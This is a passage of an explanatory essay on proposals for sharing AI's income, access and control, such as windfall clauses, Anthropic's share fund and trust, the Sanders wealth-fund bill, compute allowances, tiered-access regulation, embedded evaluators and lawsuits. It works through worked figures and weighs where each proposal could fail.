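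Eighty-six percent of them said AI made their work faster, 57 percent said it made their skills more valuable, and 27 percent said it saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. Whether faster work leads to higher pay depends on their employers.

Well-paid work also uses more computing. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. But the newest users were bringing tasks from lower-paid work to Claude, so the difference may be starting to shrink.

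### People who can't use AI and people who don't

Figures on AI use group people who can't use AI with people who could but don't. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people, half the world, lack basics they need to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection or a computing device. If the same share of working-age people lack these basics, about 50 percent of them can't use AI, 19 percent do, and the remaining 31 percent could but don't.

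In the US, most non-users belong to the last group. By Microsoft's count, about two-thirds of working-age Americans don't use AI, though nearly all of them could open a free chatbot today. A roofer may have no use for a chatbot at work, and a retired teacher may distrust it. Access to a better model would change little for either of them, but they could still gain from AI through cheaper goods, a pension fund that owns shares, or a hospital that uses it well.

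A farmer in Malawi with no electricity can't choose to use AI, and even a connection might not be enough. Microsoft found that countries where people mostly speak languages with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less than their incomes and internet access would predict. A model that answers badly in Chichewa is of little use to someone who speaks only Chichewa. Developers can fix this faster than governments can build power lines. In early 2026, AI use grew especially quickly in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, which Microsoft attributes partly to models getting better at Asian languages.

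## Proposals for sharing AI's gains and control

Benefit-sharing is any arrangement that passes income, access or control from AI's owners to others. Someone who has lost a salary mainly needs income, while a hospital waiting for a security model mainly needs access. Neither can count on keeping these benefits without some control over whoever provides them.

### Income that companies promise

A Windfall Clause is a promise a company makes, before it has a serious prospect of earning enormous profits from AI, to give away part of any such profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) ties the payment to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

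| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in a year when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent on the next $2,412 billion and 20 percent on the remaining $2,320 billion:

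0.01 × $2,412bn + 0.20 × $2,320bn ≈ $488bn

That is just under 10 percent of its profit. Under the clause, a very rich company that earned less would owe a much smaller share. If world product were $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $200 billion would owe $0.8 billion, or 0.4 percent of its profit.

Only the company has to agree. American courts generally let directors give money away if they could reasonably expect the company to benefit, and they judge the decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost of signing at about $650 million for a company with a 1 percent chance of such profits, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave that year. Directors who waited until the profits arrived would find a gift of $488 billion much harder to justify.

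O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company could escape a windfall clause through contractual loopholes or creative accounting, or refuse to pay. They accept that taxation might be better overall, but point out that a clause needs only a willing company, not a political majority, and can send money across borders. No leading developer is known to have signed one.

Anthropic has committed shares instead of future profits. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it sets aside 5 percent of its shares for a new fund, which might give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the first 5 percent at about $74 billion in late November and found no timetable for paying it out. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the public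 receives nothing until the fund gives something away. The company has not yet explained in detail how it will govern the fund.

Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. Employees' donations are further along. About half the staff take part in a programme in which the company matches each share they pledge with up to three more, but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

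The OpenAI Foundation already owns its stake in OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives that figure for the end of 2025 and reports that the Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, or 2.5 cents for every $100 it held. The comparison is a little unfair because the restructuring that fixed the stake came only in October 2025 and shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the Foundation's 2026 grants will be a better test.

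### Income that governments collect

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a public fund run by a seven-member commission, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The government would also get votes and board seats, so the public would share in control as well as income.

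McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports an estimated value of $7 trillion and a first annual dividend of 5 percent. Divided among about 340 million people, that gives:

0.05 × $7 trillion ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,030 each

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that the plan includes money for housing and other public needs. A family of four would receive $4,000 a year, enough to notice, but a claims worker who lost a $40,000 salary would get back less than 3 percent of it. The payment would also shrink if share prices fell, which the transfer itself might cause.

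Congress and the president would have to approve the transfer, and the courts might decide whether it stands. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that companies or shareholders could challenge it as unconstitutional. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. If judges applied that rule and ordered payment at market value, the government would pay about as much as the fund received.

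A tax is legally safer. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Mark Kelly that would use a tax to help people who lose their jobs to AI. But a tax on profits raises little from a developer that reports losses, even while the rising value of its shares makes its owners rich. A public fund that held those shares would also gain from that rise.

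Neither bill is known to have become law. Interest in public ownership goes beyond the left. President Trump has talked with the industry about government stakes in AI companies, but no details were public as of July.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, which shows that such a scheme can last. But a government can also reduce the payments, as in 2016, when the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget deficit.

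Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes different measures depending on how bad job losses become. Governments would first collect better data on the losses. They would then try to slow them with tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs, grants for training, and wage insurance, which covers some or all of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

Wage insurance and tax breaks for keeping employees fit poorly with the evidence so far. In the payroll data, companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing staff. A graduate who never got a first job has no previous salary to insure and no job for a tax break to protect. A subsidy for hiring junior staff would help her more directly.

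If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, Amodei would go further and support a large part of the workforce. He suggests a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, funded by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. Another option is universal capital accounts, which would give each person investments. A government could cancel next year's basic income more easily than it could confiscate investments people already owned, though those short of money might have to sell them. Amodei's own company would presumably pay such a tax, which makes the proposal more credible, but the essay gives no rates. He also thinks that people's need for purpose and agency matters more than income in the end, and that policy can't meet that need directly.

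### Public computing and public models

A government can also buy AI chips and let researchers, hospitals or small firms use them. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend a plan for public-interest computing that covers developing, adapting and running models. Funding for running models matters because a ministry that pays only for training may end up with a model it can't afford to offer anyone. Stinckwich and colleagues also want public support for training data in local languages, and regular reports on results before funders renew their support.

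Public institutions can build models of their own. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

Training a trillion-parameter model can take 10²⁶ operations. A public model trained with roughly a sixteenth of that can serve languages and uses that companies neglect, but it cannot replace a frontier model. Closing the gap would take far more public money every year, and a government that paid for it would be tempted to decide what the model could say.

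To be certified as a digital public good, an AI system must be both open and designed to do no harm, and these requirements conflict. In a foreword to the report by Stinckwich and colleagues, two Asian Development Bank officials warn that requiring full openness of training data and weights could make misuse easier. This may be one reason no AI system has qualified. Stinckwich and colleagues propose treating openness as a matter of degree, so a system might qualify without publishing everything.

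### Computing allowances for individuals

In 2024 Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of an AI model's computing power to use, sell or give away. An allowance of $20 a month for every American would cost about $82 billion a year. That allowance would let a student or a one-person business do more, but it would hardly put them on equal terms with OpenAI's researchers. The median researcher there was using over $13,000 of model time a month by August.

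If people could sell their computing allowance, those with no use for AI would receive income, but large companies would probably buy up much of the computing. If sales were banned, the allowance would be worth nothing to people without electricity or an internet connection. A company that gave people its own computing would also keep control over which model they got and what that model refused to do.

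### Regulators that decide who gets access

Toh and Jain want public bodies, not companies, to administer access tiers. Their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) has three:

| Tier | Who could use it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Few; the developer can publish the weights |
| AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration, identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises |
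| Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organisations with a legitimate need | Hosted or structured access, with full records and the power to withdraw it |

A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it is meant for, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a system rated 2 for capability but 3 for autonomy would go in the frontier tier. National AI safety institutes would apply the scheme, and an international standards body would publish the criteria.

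This would remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company vets customers who are also its competitors. But it could leave the public with less access than it has now. Toh and Jain place systems that can create sub-agents at the top of their autonomy scale, which pushes them towards the frontier tier. Anyone can now buy access to Claude Fable 5.2, which can direct hundreds of copies of itself, but under a strict reading of MAIAM only vetted organisations could use it.

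Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. They rely on a broad middle tier, and on access for researchers and auditors, to reduce that concentration. They also accept that weights leak, that some countries will let developers publish anyway, and that methods for testing models are still immature. Legislatures would have to give the regulators their powers, and several countries would have to coordinate. The regulators would also need to give reasons for refusals and hear appeals, because otherwise applicants would only exchange one gatekeeper for another.

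### Sharing with poorer countries

Most of the proposals for sharing income would share it only within one country. AI companies earn money around the world, but the dividend from Sanders's fund would go to people in the US. If the fund divided the same $350 billion among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $43. For someone living on $2.15 a day, that is 20 days' income. American voters have little reason to approve such a plan, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues count payments abroad among the main advantages of a Windfall Clause.

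Amodei proposes sharing benefits through a coalition of democracies. Members would trade chips freely, defend one another and coordinate how they bring AI's benefits to developing countries. For example, they could align their rules for approving medicines so that drugs developed with AI reached patients sooner. A poor country could gain from this without running a frontier model. But the coalition would also deny chips to its adversaries and aim to put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage. A country might have to choose its allies by who offers it medicine and computing power, and people whose government refused to join would have had no say in that decision.

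### Trusts and nonprofits that control companies

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects four of the company's seven directors now that the company is publicly listed. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust because the law on public benefit corporations makes directors directly accountable only to shareholders.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Because the founders and many employees own shares, they would often profit from doing so. An earlier version of the trust also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Shortly before the listing, the pseudonymous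 writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement was not public.

It is also unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board that decision. He called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

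OpenAI's history suggests that even a clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive may not be enough for a board to control a company. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, but a board that dismissed a chief executive over safety could also be forced to back down if employees and investors were prepared to leave with that executive.

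California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, helped strengthen the OpenAI Foundation's rights. He investigated the company's restructuring for a year and a half and won concessions, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The agreement lets the Foundation's safety committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Under earlier plans, the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, describes a special share that lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its 26 percent stake to raise money for charity.

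This is a good example of outside pressure changing how an AI company governs itself. But Bonta had unusual leverage, because OpenAI wanted his agreement before it restructured. The Foundation must now use its rights itself. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. They could have to vote on whether to overrule a decision they had already approved. In ordinary cases, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

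### Evaluators, assemblies and courts

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company and see things the public can't. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that Anthropic had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

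If these evaluators find a serious danger, they can warn the company and publish what the company allows, but they can't stop a release. The company can also end the arrangement. In METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Amodei's essay proposes giving evaluators more influence by making tests compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Qualified outsiders would test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could then block a model with unacceptable risks. The evaluators might be officials or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. But private firms would have a reason to be lenient if developers could choose and pay them.

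Citizens' assemblies would give a say to people who are neither experts nor investors. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chairperson recommended changing the abortion law, parliament called a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2018. The assembly mattered because elected politicians took up its advice and the electorate had the final vote. An assembly on AI could decide, for example, whether hospitals should get a new security model before banks. AI companies have so far used public input mainly as advice. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot and trained an experimental model on the result, but the company was not obliged to use those principles in its products.

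Courts can bind a company that hasn't made a voluntary commitment. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

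The suit could force executives to explain under oath why they are building something they call so dangerous. But executives can warn about a risk without admitting that their company has broken the law, and a judge may think that legislators should decide whether to stop a whole industry. Even a complete victory wouldn't directly share AI's gains or control with the public. It would stop the companies from gaining more power, but it would also block any benefits their next models might have brought, and it wouldn't apply to developers in China.

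### Whether later income can replace access or influence

Most arrangements already in force are ones that companies could set up by themselves, and these are also the easiest for companies to weaken.

| Arrangement | Who has to agree | How it could fail | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The company | It hides profits or refuses to pay | No leading developer known to have signed |
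| Anthropic's fund | Its board and shareholders | It pays out slowly or badly | Shares committed; no payout timetable |
| Sanders's wealth fund | Congress and the president | Courts strike it down or a later Congress changes it | Bill |
| MAIAM | Legislatures in several countries | Weights leak or some countries refuse to join | Academic proposal |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's founders and shareholders | Founders and employees overrule it | In force |
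| Embedded evaluators | The company | It redacts findings or ends access | In force at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Citizens' assembly | Whoever is to follow its advice | They ignore it | Mostly advisory |

Money can make up for some lost access. If a design firm loses business because it waits six months for a better model, a large enough payment would cover the loss. But a payment in 2030 can't restore medical records that criminals destroyed in 2026, or give a graduate back the years she would have spent learning her profession.

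Money cannot easily replace influence, because people without influence may never receive the money. If a payment is due in ten years and whoever promised it has a 10 percent chance of cancelling it each year, the chance that it survives is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A promise of $10,000 is then worth about $3,500 on average, before allowing for the wait. People with a vote or a seat on the board can lower the yearly risk of cancellation. Income received early can also help, because people can spend it on lawyers, unions and campaigns.

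### Whether promises would bind a much more powerful company

Signing a Windfall Clause has a low expected cost because the windfall is unlikely. If the windfall comes, though, a company might save hundreds of billions of dollars a year by breaking its promise. The company in the earlier example would owe $488 billion. If its turnover were $10 trillion and the penalty for not paying were 3 percent of turnover, the same rate as the EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models, it could pay a $300 billion fine instead and save $188 billion. To deter this, the contract would need a penalty larger than the debt and a court able to collect it.

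Handing over assets early is safer for the recipients than promising to pay later. The OpenAI Foundation already holds its shares in the company, whereas charities depend on Anthropic's founders keeping their promises to give. A commitment is also safer if several independent parties must agree to any change in its terms, and if an outsider such as an attorney general can enforce them.

None of these proposals would work against a company that could ignore the courts, because share certificates, trust agreements and tax laws have to be enforced. These methods can restrain a company that is enormously rich but still has to obey the law, so governments and the public have most to gain by settling the terms while every AI developer still has to obey it. Voluntary pledges are the weakest protection because they depend on the company's current and future leaders keeping the same intentions.

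### Slower investment and wider danger

The most common objection to sharing income is that investors will put less money into AI if they keep less of the return. Suppose an investment has a 15 percent chance of paying back ten times its cost and otherwise pays nothing. On average it returns $1.50 for every dollar. If investors expect the government to take half of any payout, the average return falls to 75 cents and they won't invest.

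The effect on investment depends on the proposal. Sanders's transfer would happen once, so in theory it wouldn't reduce the return on new investment. But investors who had just lost half their shares might reasonably expect it to happen again. A Windfall Clause should discourage them much less, because a company owes nothing unless it makes enormous profits, and even with a profit of $5 trillion it would keep over 90 percent. A company that signed could still lose funding to a competitor that hadn't, which is an argument for a tax that covers every company. People who think AI is advancing too fast may not mind if investment slows, although slower progress would also delay new medicines and leave less income to share.

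Another objection is that sharing could spread dangerous capabilities. This hardly applies to sharing income, since a dividend doesn't help anyone build a weapon. It applies strongly to open weights and less to hosted access, which a provider can monitor and withdraw. Control can be shared without spreading capabilities, because a trustee can vote on a release without having a copy of the model. However, evaluators who work inside a company create more chances for leaks and theft.

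When a model has the most dangerous capabilities, sharing its products, such as drugs, vaccines and software repairs, is safer than sharing the model itself. But people who receive only the products depend entirely on the model's owners to decide what to make. The case for giving outsiders a binding say in how the owners use a model is therefore stronger when the model is more dangerous.
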